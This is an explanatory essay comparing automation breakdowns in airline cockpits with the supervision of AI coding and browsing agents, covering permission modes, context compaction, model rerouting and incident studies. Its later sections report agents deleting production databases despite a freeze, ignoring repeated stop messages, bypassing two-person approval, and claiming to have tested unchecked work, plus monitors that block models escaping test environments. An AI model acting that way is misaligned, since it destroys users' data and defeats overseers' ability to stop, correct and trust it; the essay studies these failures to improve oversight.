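Crew 12 ran short of time because it turned towards the runway early. It had acted on the engines immediately and had just enough time to manage them while flying parallel to the runway, but the turn left too little time to evaluate anything. The crew carried out one of the seven engine items and one of the eight approach items. The scenario did not force the early turn, since a crew could stabilise the aircraft by reducing thrust on the damaged engines. Crew 4 also lost time through a short turn and scored zero for the approach.

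Crew 11, by contrast, recovered from a poor start. Its pilots handled the engines badly because their discussion and actions were out of step, but they then gained time, planned further ahead and matched the best score on the second approach. Stanton and colleagues also saw frequent recoveries in their gas network teams.

### An A330 with a fault in no manual

The second scenario began with a departure from Amsterdam as a line of thunderstorms approached the airport. About nine minutes after takeoff, the oil temperature in engine 2 began to rise. If the crew did nothing for two minutes, they received a warning to shut the engine down. Lightning then struck the aircraft and caused two more faults.

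One fault was in the thrust lever of engine 1. Mohrmann and Field (2017) describe its effect in *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck*, their own study of the same scenario. Without the autothrust, engine 1 ran close to full power until the crew extended the landing gear or the slats on the front of the wings, when it dropped to idle. The pilots could not set any thrust in between, which made it hard to plan a descent.

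The other fault affected the autothrust itself. It still worked in modes that keep thrust constant and use pitch to control speed, but it disconnected in any mode that uses thrust to control speed. No manual described this fault, because the scenario's designers invented it. The crew had to take over thrust without knowing why, and this could happen again each time they changed mode.

The pilots also had to decide where to land. Amsterdam was convenient for the airline, but the storms were likely to close it soon and strong crosswinds were expected. The alternatives, which included Brussels, had better weather.

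Woltjer and colleagues report on nine crews and give each an expert score for how well it anticipated problems. They call targeting "goal setting" and monitoring "planning". The ratios below are calculated from the paper's activity counts because two of its printed ratios, for crews 106 and 109, are too low.

| Crew | Landed at | Anticipation score, out of 6 | All activities | Goal setting per planning activity | Regulating per planning activity |
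|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Brussels | 5 | 46 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 102 | Brussels | 4 | 76 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 106 | Brussels | 6 | 28 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 108 | Brussels | 6 | 63 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| **Average, higher scores** | | | | **0.25** | **0.60** |
| 103 | Amsterdam | 2 | 106 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| 104 | Brussels, after two attempts at Amsterdam | 3 | 200 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| 107 | Amsterdam | 2 | 31 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
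| 109 | Amsterdam | 3 | 48 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| 110 | Amsterdam | 2 | 42 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| **Average, lower scores** | | | | **0.16** | **0.66** |

Woltjer and colleagues conclude that higher-scoring crews did more goal setting and less regulating relative to their planning. The averages support the claim about goal setting better than the one about regulating, since the difference in regulating is small and the crew that regulated least, 107, had one of the lowest scores. Even the difference in goal setting is uncertain. Crews 109 and 110 had low scores but a higher ratio of goal setting to planning than three of the four high-scoring crews. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine crews into groups of four and five, 12 give the group of four at least as large an advantage, so a random division would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten.

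### Stuck in short-term planning

The low-scoring crews were also active. One of them, crew 104, had 200 recorded activities, while crew 106, which had a perfect score, had 28. Part of this gap reflects how long each crew stayed in the air, but it is still evidence against the idea that good crews simply talk and plan more.

What the pilots planned seems to have mattered more. Woltjer and colleagues divided planning into short-term matters, such as continuing the descent or asking for a heading around a storm, and long-term ones, such as choosing an airport or requesting its weather. The high-scoring crews gathered information early about the rest of the flight and took considerably less time to decide where to land.

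Some low-scoring crews got stuck in short-term planning. They worked on the engines, the descent path and the nearest clouds, and discussed where to land only when they were close to Amsterdam, where the bad weather came as another surprise. Each short-term problem was real, and solving it could feel like progress, but the pilots were still flying to an airport they had not properly chosen. In the layered model, they were busy with the monitoring loop and had not updated the goal in the targeting loop.

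Other low-scoring crews decided quickly, on little information, and considered no alternative. They did not get stuck, but they failed to test the goal against what was happening. The low-scoring group's average combines these two patterns, which may be why its ratios vary so much.

The crews' activity consisted of actions and planning, which included goal setting. In the five minutes after deciding to cancel the flight, actions made up 48 percent of activity in crews that landed at Amsterdam and 24 percent in crews that landed at Brussels. In the last five minutes before the landing decision, they made up 38 and 12 percent. Early planning may lead to a better choice of airport, or crews heading for nearby Amsterdam may have had more to do at once.

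The pilots' own accounts favour the first reading. *Final report of research methods and results* (Rankin, Ekström and colleagues, 2015) describes interviews held after the flights. Few of the crews that landed at Amsterdam had considered another airport, and they said they chose Amsterdam because it was their home base. Most said the weather there had surprised them. The crews that got stuck also felt short of time towards the end, while those who understood their options better did not. This resembles crew 12's early turn on the 747, though here the crews lost time by putting off a decision.

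### Reframing after a surprise

The loops show where a crew's attention went, but not why its pilots kept to an outdated understanding of the flight. *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) addresses this with interviews in which 20 airline pilots described 48 surprises they had experienced.

They call a person's current understanding a frame. It links separate observations into an explanation and sets up expectations, which guide what the person looks at next. When an observation does not fit, the person may explain it away, extend the frame to include it, compare several explanations or switch to a new frame. Reframing is the process of moving from surprise to an understanding that fits the observations again.

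In one case, a crew kept their frame despite evidence against it. While the captain was out of the cockpit, the first officer saw a warning that the two wing tanks held different amounts of fuel and concluded that there was a leak. The captain came back and agreed. The leak checklist included checks for other causes, but they worked through it and shut down a healthy engine. They never noticed that one tank still held as much fuel as before takeoff, which pointed to a faulty valve between the tanks. Another pilot in the study said that "checklists and procedures encourage you to keep moving, not to understand the problem".

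Sometimes reframing succeeds but takes too long. A captain who meant to disconnect the autothrottle on approach pressed the go-around button instead. The aircraft pitched up under full power and gained 600 to 700 feet before the captain disconnected the automation and decided to abandon the landing. The first officer described having to switch from picturing an automatic approach to picturing a hand-flown go-around. Rankin and colleagues call this rapid frame-switching.

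The studies also describe pilots who stop looking for an explanation. One crew received a warning that its airspeed sensors disagreed, yet all the airspeed displays matched. More warnings followed, and then the autothrottle added power during the descent and the aircraft began to climb. After three or four minutes of confusion, the captain switched off the automation and flew by hand. The crew still did not know what had failed, but could now predict the aircraft's behaviour. In the layered model, the captain set a clear target for the lower loops without first working out the problem in the higher ones. The crews that kept roughly their cruise attitude after losing their speed readings did much the same.

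Some pilots recommended taking over by hand whenever the automation is confusing. Others preferred to leave it on, because flying by hand takes effort they may need to solve the problem, and an abrupt takeover can make things worse. Together, Air France 447 and Nagoya show that neither rule is safe in every case.

The interviews are good evidence that pilots experience surprises in these ways, but weak evidence of how often they do. Memories change, and 14 of the 20 pilots were instructors or examiners. Rankin and colleagues treat the cases as approximate accounts from which to form hypotheses. One hypothesis is that the A330 crews got stuck because they kept seeing the flight as a return to base with engine trouble, so they had no reason to ask about Brussels.

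### What the expert scores can support

Both experiments were small, and the first included only nine of its 12 crews in the comparison. Woltjer and colleagues chose crews whose scores were near the top or bottom of the range. Leaving out the middle tends to make a relationship look stronger than it is. It also means that someone had looked at the scores before the comparison. They describe the two assessments as independent, but a rater who knows that a crew scored badly may judge its behaviour as more disorderly.

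The researchers ran no statistical test. They numbered the control modes from 1 to 4 and plotted them against the scores, but warned that neither set of numbers is a true measurement scale. The raters settled the coding by consensus, so there is no figure for how often raters working separately would have agreed.

Another problem is that the control modes and the expert scores partly reward the same behaviour. A crew gets a higher control mode for evaluating its situation thoroughly. Six of the eight scoring items for the 747's second approach also reward gathering information, reviewing or discussing, such as assessing the runway and briefing the approach, as do four of the six anticipation items for the A330. A fifth A330 item gives a point for not landing at Amsterdam, so the Brussels crews' better scores are partly a result of how the scoring was designed.

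The 747 engine score is a better test because most of its items are concrete actions, such as pulling back the right thrust levers and keeping the damaged engines below the power at which they surge. The three crews with tactical control or better carried out 62 percent of the items on average, compared with 33 percent for the other six. A sample of nine selected crews is not conclusive, but the agreement between level of control and score doesn't come mainly from counting discussion in both measures.

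Both experiments were small, but their results cannot be pooled. Rankin, Ekström and colleagues warn against comparing them because the analysis covered different things in each.

### A model that fits every flight

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still object that the layered model can describe any outcome once it is known. Every activity on a flight deck belongs to some loop, so every flight fits the model. If a crew talks for a long time and lands safely, an analyst can call the talk strategic control. If the crew runs out of time, the analyst can call it "discussion and inaction". Quick action can likewise be called sensible prioritising or poor evaluation.

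The A330 analysis partly supports this objection. When the researchers plotted short-term and long-term planning over time, they found no clear pattern. They then examined more closely how each crew reached its decision and identified four strategies, in groups they had already formed from the scores. They report that they refined the method repeatedly. This is a reasonable way to explore unfamiliar data, but a pattern found by searching needs to be confirmed with new crews.

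Woltjer and colleagues reply that the layered analysis explains how a crew's action arose from its tasks, plans and goals, and what followed from it, whereas an expert score only records whether the crew carried out an expected action. In the Amsterdam landings, for example, a crew that was preoccupied with its engines and one that decided in haste would both score no point, but they would need different training.

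This shows that the model is useful for description, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. An explanation of how an action arose can also be made to fit afterwards, and a different explanation might fit too. An explanation is testable only if it rules something out in advance.

Mohrmann and Field came closer to this. They taught crews to stabilise the aircraft and gain time first, then to move repeatedly between identifying the problem, acting and planning for the long term. They predicted that trained crews would follow this order more closely, and that those that did would score higher on 30 desirable actions and decisions. Of their 14 crews, seven had only the training, four had the training and a new display of risks, and three had neither.

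The first prediction mostly failed. Training alone did not produce the intended behaviour and sometimes had the opposite effect, though the display led crews to plan more for possible problems. In line with the second prediction, several behaviours were associated with higher scores, but none of these associations remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons. With 14 crews, the evidence is too weak to confirm or reject the idea. If some of these crews were also among Woltjer and colleagues' A330 crews, differences in training could account for part of the earlier results.

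If struggling crews fail to connect their immediate problems with their goal, then prompting them to make that connection should help more than prompting them about the next task. To test this, researchers could run a few dozen new crews through the A330 scenario and have a controller call each crew two minutes after the lightning. The controller would ask half the crews where they intend to land and what would change their minds, and ask the other half an equally long question about their engine settings. To avoid rewarding crews for discussion itself, the researchers could record whether each crew landed at the first attempt, within the aircraft's crosswind limit and with enough fuel left.

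The model predicts better landings in the first group. If both groups did equally well, the connection between loops would have added only a pause to think. If the question about the engines helped more, the advice to return early to the larger goal would be wrong for this kind of emergency.

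## The same breakdowns in the supervision of AI agents

Someone who asks an AI agent to tidy a folder or fix a bug delegates more than a pilot does by switching on an autopilot. The user sets the goal, which is targeting, and the agent usually does most of the rest. It makes a plan, chooses the next command and runs it. The user may approve the plan or each command, or may only read the result. Targets must still pass down between loops and observations must pass up, so the same kinds of breakdown between them can occur.

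### What counts as a mode

An agent's main input is a request in ordinary language, so a practical test for a mode change is whether the same request would now lead to different actions. Changes in five things pass this test to some degree: the agent's permission settings, whether it is planning or executing, its tools and credentials, what remains in its working context, and which model is answering.

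Permission settings are the clearest case, and software companies already call them modes. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, describes six. The status bar in the terminal shows which one is active:

| Status bar | What happens when the agent is about to change something |
|---|---|
| manual mode on | It asks the user before most edits, commands and network access |
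| accept edits on | It edits files in the working directory, and can delete them, without asking |
| plan mode on | It explores and proposes changes, but normally cannot edit until the user approves a plan |
| auto mode on | A second AI model reviews riskier actions in place of the user |
| don't ask on | The software refuses anything that would otherwise need the user's approval |
| bypass permissions on | Almost everything runs immediately, without prompts or checks |

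The status bar does roughly the job of an airliner's mode annunciator and has similar weaknesses. "Don't ask on" could suggest that the agent goes ahead without asking, but the software refuses the actions it would otherwise ask about. "Plan mode on" covers two behaviours, so a user can read the label correctly and still be surprised. Normally the software blocks edits during planning. If the user started a terminal session with bypass permissions available, the agent is still instructed not to edit, but any edit it attempts will run.

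Moving from planning to executing is also a mode change, and users can trigger it by accident. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab steps through the permission modes, so during planning it takes the user out of plan mode. While the agent is waiting for an answer to its plan, the same keys approve the plan, and the agent starts editing. Anthropic tells users to press Escape first. Someone who reaches for Shift+Tab just as the plan appears is in much the same position as the MD-88 captain, who turned the vertical speed wheel just after the autopilot had changed mode.

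An agent's tools and credentials, which determine what its actions can affect, are harder to see than its permission mode, which determines whether it asks before acting. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in the coding tool Cursor doing a routine task for a company called PocketOS. The agent used an access token that had been issued for managing domain names but also carried authority over the company's live systems. In about nine seconds, it deleted the production database and all the backups stored with it. No setting had changed, but the people involved apparently did not know how much the token allowed.

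An agent with elevated credentials can also bypass a check that depends on a second person. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. This let it make production changes without the two-person approval they normally required. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

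An agent's working context is the text its model can take into account at a given moment, such as the user's requests, files and the results of earlier commands. When a long task fills this space, the software condenses the earlier text, a step called compaction, and instructions can get lost. Anthropic warns Claude Code users about this. If a user in auto mode writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload its changes, the reviewing model will block uploads. Because that model rereads the conversation at each check, the block can disappear if compaction removes the message, whereas a deny rule in the settings stays in force.

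A model's response can depend on every word in its context, so calling each possible context a mode would make the term useless. Standing instructions are worth counting as modes because users can name them and expect them to last. Counting them also fits Rushby's matching rule, since a user needs to know whether an instruction like "don't push" still applies, but not everything else in the agent's context.

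### Mode changes the user did not command

A software update can change the mode an agent starts in. Claude Code used to start in Manual mode unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it generally available in July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Later versions made auto mode the default for most interactive sessions, first on some subscription plans and then on all. Users who had never chosen a mode went from approving most changes themselves to having a second model review them. In the terminal, Claude Code displays a notice of the change once, at the top of the first affected session.

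The model that answers can change in the middle of a conversation. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests for possible misuse. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy Fable's abilities, would go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It promised to tell users every time and put the share of sessions affected at under 5 percent. A user who selects Fable and gets an answer from Opus has experienced an indirect mode change.

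When a conversation switches from Fable 5 to Opus, the current apps show the user a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The model selector then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page the user has never seen can cause the switch. A user who misses the notice during a long task may then give Opus work they would have trusted only to Fable.

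Users can turn automatic switching off. The conversation then pauses when a classifier blocks a request, and the user decides whether to rephrase it or send it to another model. This avoids the indirect mode change, but the task stops until someone responds.

Anthropic's API, the interface for software developers, instead blocks flagged requests to Fable by default and returns a reason, according to the model's safety document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Developers can choose to have another model answer, and the response then records the switch. In either case the information goes to a program, so whether the user of another company's agent sees it depends on that company.

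One of Fable's safeguards was at first invisible to users. It applied to requests about developing the most advanced AI models, such as building the systems that train them. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard would make Fable's answers to these requests less effective without telling the user, rather than switch to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Goldman, 2026). AI researchers and developers objected strongly, and the next day the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Under the revised system card, these requests fall back to Opus too.

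For the few users it affected, the hidden version of the safeguard was harder to detect than most indirect mode changes in aviation. A pilot who misses a mode change can usually find it on the annunciator, while a Fable user could have checked everything on the screen and still believed that the model was answering with its full capability. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, but in one paragraph of a 319-page document.

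OpenAI has also rerouted requests. A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's community forum, appears to quote OpenAI as planning to notify users of its coding agent, Codex, when safety checks sent their requests to another model. This suggests that some users were not being told at the time. By April, the product showed a notice and the logs recorded the model's name, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an independent guide. For some uses of the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a message that warns users that extra safety checks may take time and offers a retry with a faster, possibly less capable model. A user who accepts the retry has chosen the change of model, so the change is no longer indirect.

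A notice does not guarantee that the user knows about the change. Pilots miss many of the mode changes shown on the display in front of them, and a person who has left an agent to work alone may not be looking at the screen.

### What 695 incident reports can show

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how agents fail the people who use or encounter them. Their cases came from two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for agent products, for a tag that marks incidents involving agents, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the original news reports and kept 695.

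Their definition of an agent is broader than the one used here and includes chatbots, voice assistants and driver assistance systems in cars. They coded 453 of the incidents as low autonomy, meaning that a person was involved in each contribution the system made. In the other 242, the system took the lead, which is closer to an AI agent in the narrower sense.

Wang and colleagues derived 12 kinds of failure from the incidents. They call these failure modes, which have nothing to do with automation modes. One incident can count under several:

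| Kind of failure | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Unclear provenance | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |
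| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 |

Three of these concern supervision most directly. Limited visibility means users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next. Insufficient control means they cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain it. In a boundary violation, the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated.

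The coding seems reliable. Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents, and their agreement on the kinds of failure ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The search for incidents was incomplete. The researchers checked 280 randomly chosen records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, though none of these needed a new category. This implies that the search missed about 230 altogether.

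Wang and colleagues warn that the counts describe publicly reported failures and do not measure how common each kind is. This matters especially for limited visibility, because the coders relied on published reports, and a news story about a deleted database may not mention what was on the user's screen beforehand. They recorded limited visibility in 38 incidents, but users may also have been unable to see what was happening in some of the other 657. Boundary violation, at the other extreme, is a very broad category that includes an image tool lightening an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

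Of the 60 incidents in which someone could see the failure but had no time to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy, the largest contrast in the table. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that an agent working alone may return control only after it has done something consequential. But most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the contrast partly reflects differences between older and newer products and changes in what journalists found worth reporting.

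### Sorting the incidents by kind of breakdown

Four of the incidents show how far the list of five breakdowns between loops carries over. One of them needs two rows because it involved two separate failures:

| Incident | What the user had asked for | What the agent did | Closest kind of breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Find cheap eggs nearby | Bought a dozen for about $31 | A lower loop changed what it was doing |
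| Photographs | Clean up a desktop | Removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs | A missing report, which the list leaves out |
| Inbox, at first | Suggest deletions and wait for approval | Began deleting | A lower loop changed what it was doing |
| Inbox, later | Stop | Continued | None |
| Database | Make no changes | Deleted the production database | None |

When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs, it charged a purchase to his card. This was an automation surprise, but perhaps not mode confusion. He was mistaken about the agent's mode if he thought it could only search. But he may have known that it could buy things and expected it to ask first, in which case he mispredicted its behaviour, not its mode. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent set up only to report would have responded to the same request with a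 list.

Two links failed in the case of the photographs. Wang and colleagues think that the agent, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, misread an ordinary request. This resembles the wrong target at Cali, where the crew chose the wrong beacon, but here the user had entered nothing incorrect. The request to "clean up" did not specify what the agent could remove. The user also could not see which files it was removing, and so could not correct the misreading in time.

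The inbox belonged to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, who was using an agent called OpenClaw. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and not to act until told to. According to Yue's account, which Willison quotes, this had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the original instruction. This is the closest match to an indirect mode change on the flight deck. As with the MD-88's altitude capture, a restriction Yue had set stopped applying without any command to lift it. Yue apparently discovered this from the agent's behaviour, as flight crews usually discover mode changes from the aircraft's.

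The next problem was stopping the agent. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked it what it was doing, then sent three messages over the next three minutes telling it to stop. It kept running commands until Yue reached the computer and ended the process. Wang and colleagues report that it irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them.

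By the time Yue sent those messages, Yue knew what the agent was doing. The conflict resembles the one at Nagoya, except that the crew and the autopilot there were both moving the aircraft's control surfaces, while Yue could only send messages, which had no effect. Either the messages did not reach the model in time, or the model received them and carried on. The first fault requires a stop button that works independently of the conversation. The second requires both that button and a model that follows instructions more reliably.

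The database deletion fits the list least well. A company founder had put the coding agent of Replit, a software company, under an explicit freeze and repeatedly told it not to change anything, but it deleted the production database. The founder had given the right instruction and correctly understood that it was in force. The agent later reported that it had acted "during an active code and action freeze". An agent's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but nothing in this one suggests that the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context the way Yue's instruction had.

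An analyst could still argue that this was mode confusion because the founder mistook an instruction for a mode. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into a prompt against its other instructions, so the prohibition does not physically prevent anything. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic similarly distinguishes boundaries stated in conversation from deny rules. But it stretches mode confusion to cover anyone who expects a clear instruction to be followed, and it obscures the remedy. A display of the instructions still in force might have warned Yue, but the founder already knew that the freeze was in force and needed an agent without the access to delete the database.

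The list of five is based on the assumption that a lower loop will pursue the target it is given if it has accurate data and nothing opposes it. The Replit case contradicts that assumption, and Yue's stop messages may too.

None of the four incidents clearly involved a lower loop that acted on false data and reported nothing wrong. But agents can cause a related problem by misreporting their own work. Anthropic's system card gives examples of the model calling a software release healthy without enough checking, or claiming to have tested work end to end when it had not. A user who accepts such a report plans the next step using false information, much as the Turkish Airlines autothrottle reduced thrust because of a false height reading.

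None of the four was an unexplained handover either. Such handovers may be rare in incident databases because an agent that merely stops is unlikely to make the news. Claude Code has a similar handover, though with some explanation. If the reviewing model in auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. A user returning to a paused task can look up the blocked actions in a list, but would still have to work out whether the agent had attempted something dangerous or the reviewing model had misjudged harmless work.

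### Measuring what users know

Incident reports about agents, like pilots' reports, cannot show how often people lose track of the automation. Wang and colleagues add that neither database records how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm, or whether it had to stop for approval. Safety benchmarks don't provide this information either, because they hold the user's role fixed and test whether the model behaves safely.

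One of their incidents does include a measurement of supervision. A Tesla driver died when his car, on Autopilot, drove under a truck. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged on the trip, it gave seven visual and six audible warnings, and his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. This shows that he was not supervising the car as the system required, but we can't tell from it what he believed the car was doing, and he may have known which mode it was in.

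Beliefs have to be measured by asking, as Sarter and Woods did when they had pilots predict what the automation would do during a simulated flight. Researchers could give experienced users a long task to supervise and pause it at intervals with questions such as these:

- Which permission mode is active, and which model wrote the last answer?
- Does the restriction you set at the start still apply?
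- What will the agent do next, and will it ask you first?

Logs would supply most of the correct answers, though checking whether a restriction still applied might require testing a copy of the session. Some pauses should come just after a change the user did not command, such as a compaction or a switch of model, and others at ordinary moments. If users did worse after these changes than at ordinary moments, that would be evidence that they had missed the changes, and not just that they knew little about the product.

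Scores for predicting the next step need a baseline. If 70 percent of an agent's steps consist of reading files, a user who always answers "it will read a file" will be right 70 percent of the time without following the work at all. If p is the user's accuracy and b is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, a fairer score is

(p − b) / (1 − b)

A user who is right 76 percent of the time would then score 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than the fixed answer.

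A low score on this question may not be a problem, because people delegate work partly to avoid following every step. It matters more whether users can tell when the agent is about to delete, buy, send or publish something without asking. These steps may be rare, so the researchers should score them separately. Otherwise a user could score well by predicting hundreds of harmless file reads and still miss the one deletion.

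## Which flight deck lessons carry over to AI agents

The comparison between AI systems and flight decks predates today's agents. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) of Microsoft took four warnings from aviation: people monitor poorly when little goes wrong, struggle to take over when something does, lose skills they stop using, and trust automation too much. They were writing about assistants that work under a person's direction, and their main advice was to keep that person active in the work and clearly in charge of it.

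That advice is hard to apply to agents, because people use them largely to avoid taking an active part in the work. Aviation also has more specific remedies, but each depends on conditions such as a trained crew or a known set of modes. A remedy carries over only if agent supervision meets the same conditions or has a substitute for them.

### Display the active mode and its changes

In 2006 US regulators amended their rule on autopilots and flight directors for the first time since 1964. Rosenkrans reports that under the accompanying FAA guidance, designers should draw attention to an armed mode when it becomes active, for example by boxing and flashing its name for about ten seconds. The Flight Safety Foundation advises crews to call out every mode change aloud.

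There is little evidence of how much this helps. A US government and industry working group said that design and training had seen major improvements over the previous decade but that crews still had trouble with the automation, though this was the group's judgement rather than a measurement. Pilots also miss many of the changes that a box highlights. Those who see the new mode's name still have to know what it implies, and the Flight Safety Foundation lists knowledge of mode transitions among pilots' weaknesses.

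A mode display works if there are few enough modes to learn and somebody is looking at it. Agents can meet the first condition, since a product like Claude Code has six permission modes and a handful of models. They often fail the second because the user has gone to do something else and would miss a ten-second flash.

A notice for an agent's user therefore has to remain available until the user sees it. It could stay on the screen until the user dismisses it, and appear again in the next approval request and the final report. Unlike aircraft, most agents can also pause until the user acknowledges a mode change. If a change gives the agent more freedom, the software could hold back the next deletion or payment until the user confirms the change.

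### Avoid mode changes that nobody commanded

After studying loss-of-control accidents, a US airline safety team recommended automation that tolerates errors, or at least alerts the crew when the selected mode does not suit the aircraft's speed and height. Researchers at NASA and the manufacturer Rockwell Collins looked for mode problems at the design stage. They modelled a regional jet's flight guidance system and examined it with model checking, which Rushby had used for the MD-88, and with theorem proving, which uses logical proof to establish a system's properties. Rosenkrans reports that even this partial analysis found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, and unintended side effects.

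This shows that designers can find such traps before anyone flies the aircraft, but not that doing so has reduced accidents. The method needs a complete description of the system's states and the rules for moving between them, which nobody has for the behaviour of a large language model. But the software around the model, which controls its permissions and credentials and chooses which model answers, is ordinary code that designers can describe and check.

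One useful rule would be that an agent's permissions can shrink by themselves but never grow. If Pₙ is the set of actions the agent can take without asking after step n, then

Pₙ₊₁ ⊆ Pₙ, unless the user grants more

Auto mode in Claude Code could still pause after several blocked actions, because pausing reduces what the agent can do. A software update could not move existing users to a more permissive default without asking them. Aviation could not adopt a rule this simple, because some indirect mode changes must give the automation more control to protect the aircraft.

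The rule does not cover an instruction such as "don't push", which can still be lost in compaction although no permission has changed. The software could turn the instruction into a setting as soon as the user gives it, but this would not work for vaguer requests, such as "don't annoy the client".

The rule also doesn't cover a switch to a weaker model, which changes the quality of the agent's work but not what the agent is allowed to do. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic reversed course on its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, it stressed that its restrictions left most coding and machine learning work unaffected. But the rarer a change is, the more it needs a clear notice, because users have no reason to look for it.

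### Hand work back with a diagnosis and a safe holding action

An early alert can supply part of the diagnosis. FAA guidance suggests a warning when the autopilot is working unusually hard, an approach known as "bark before bite". This warning could reveal a growing problem such as ice on one wing. For unreliable airspeed, the holding action is to set a known pitch and thrust, which pilots can do without a diagnosis.

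The best evidence for holding actions comes from crews who lost their speed readings on flights before Flight 447 and mostly stayed near their cruise attitude. But pilots may not use the right settings promptly even when they have them. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, gave 24 airline pilots a simulated takeoff in which the speed reading gradually fell below the true speed. A checklist in the cockpit gave the correct pitch and power, yet only 12 reduced power from full throttle within two minutes.

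A holding action also has to work in whatever condition the automation leaves the aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, 737 MAX pilots were given a procedure for stopping MCAS, the function that had pushed the nose down. They had to switch off the electric trim and turn a wheel by hand. Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, explain that this failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 because the dive had made the aircraft so fast that the pilots could not turn the wheel against the force of the air on the stabiliser. Their only other option was to switch the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS.

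Agents usually have a better holding action than aircraft because they can stop while people work out what went wrong, which an aircraft can't do in mid-air. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors the company's models during tests. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

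An agent that stops partway through a task can still leave problems behind. Suppose it is moving customer records to a new database and stops halfway, while new orders keep arriving. The user has a similar problem to the first officer at Nagoya, who disconnected the autopilot but was left with the trim it had set. The handover should therefore list which steps are finished, which are half done and how to return to the last sound state. The software can take most of this from its logs. The reason for stopping matters too, but the user can look into it once the situation is stable.

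### Practise surprises and manual skill

Airlines have long trained pilots for emergencies, but often in a predictable form. In the 2013 study by Casner and others, airline pilots struggled when familiar emergencies took unfamiliar forms. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all 18 pilots handled the predictable versions correctly. Geven, an airline pilot who worked on the study, explained that routine drills do not teach pilots to recognise the many forms an emergency can take.

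A later simulator trial tested whether less predictable training would help. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a light twin-engined aircraft for about half an hour each. Ten practised the failures in mixed order, with varying wind and timing, and did not know which was coming. The other ten practised one type of failure at a time and knew what to expect. All 20 then faced a new combination, in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of those with predictable training.

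This is the strongest experimental result for any of the five lessons, but the test came straight after the practice, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts. The pace of training may also matter. *Negative transfer of training*, a stall-training trial, warns that simulated stalls that pilots start at their own pace may differ too much from real ones that surprise them.

Manual skill includes more than handling the controls. In another simulator study, 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew with different parts of the automation switched off. Their hand flying was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. (The copilots of Flight 447, by contrast, had never practised hand flying at high altitude.) But when the study's pilots had to navigate without the flight management computer, seven misjudged the point for abandoning the approach, and only one completed the exercise without a significant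 error. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors. The skills that had faded most were those of the monitoring loop, such as keeping track of position and working out what comes next.

This applies to AI agents because they take over the same kind of work. A programmer who delegates whole tasks may still write good code but gradually lose track of how the parts of a system fit together, and they need that knowledge to judge an agent's plan. Practice should therefore include planning a task and finding a fault without the agent.

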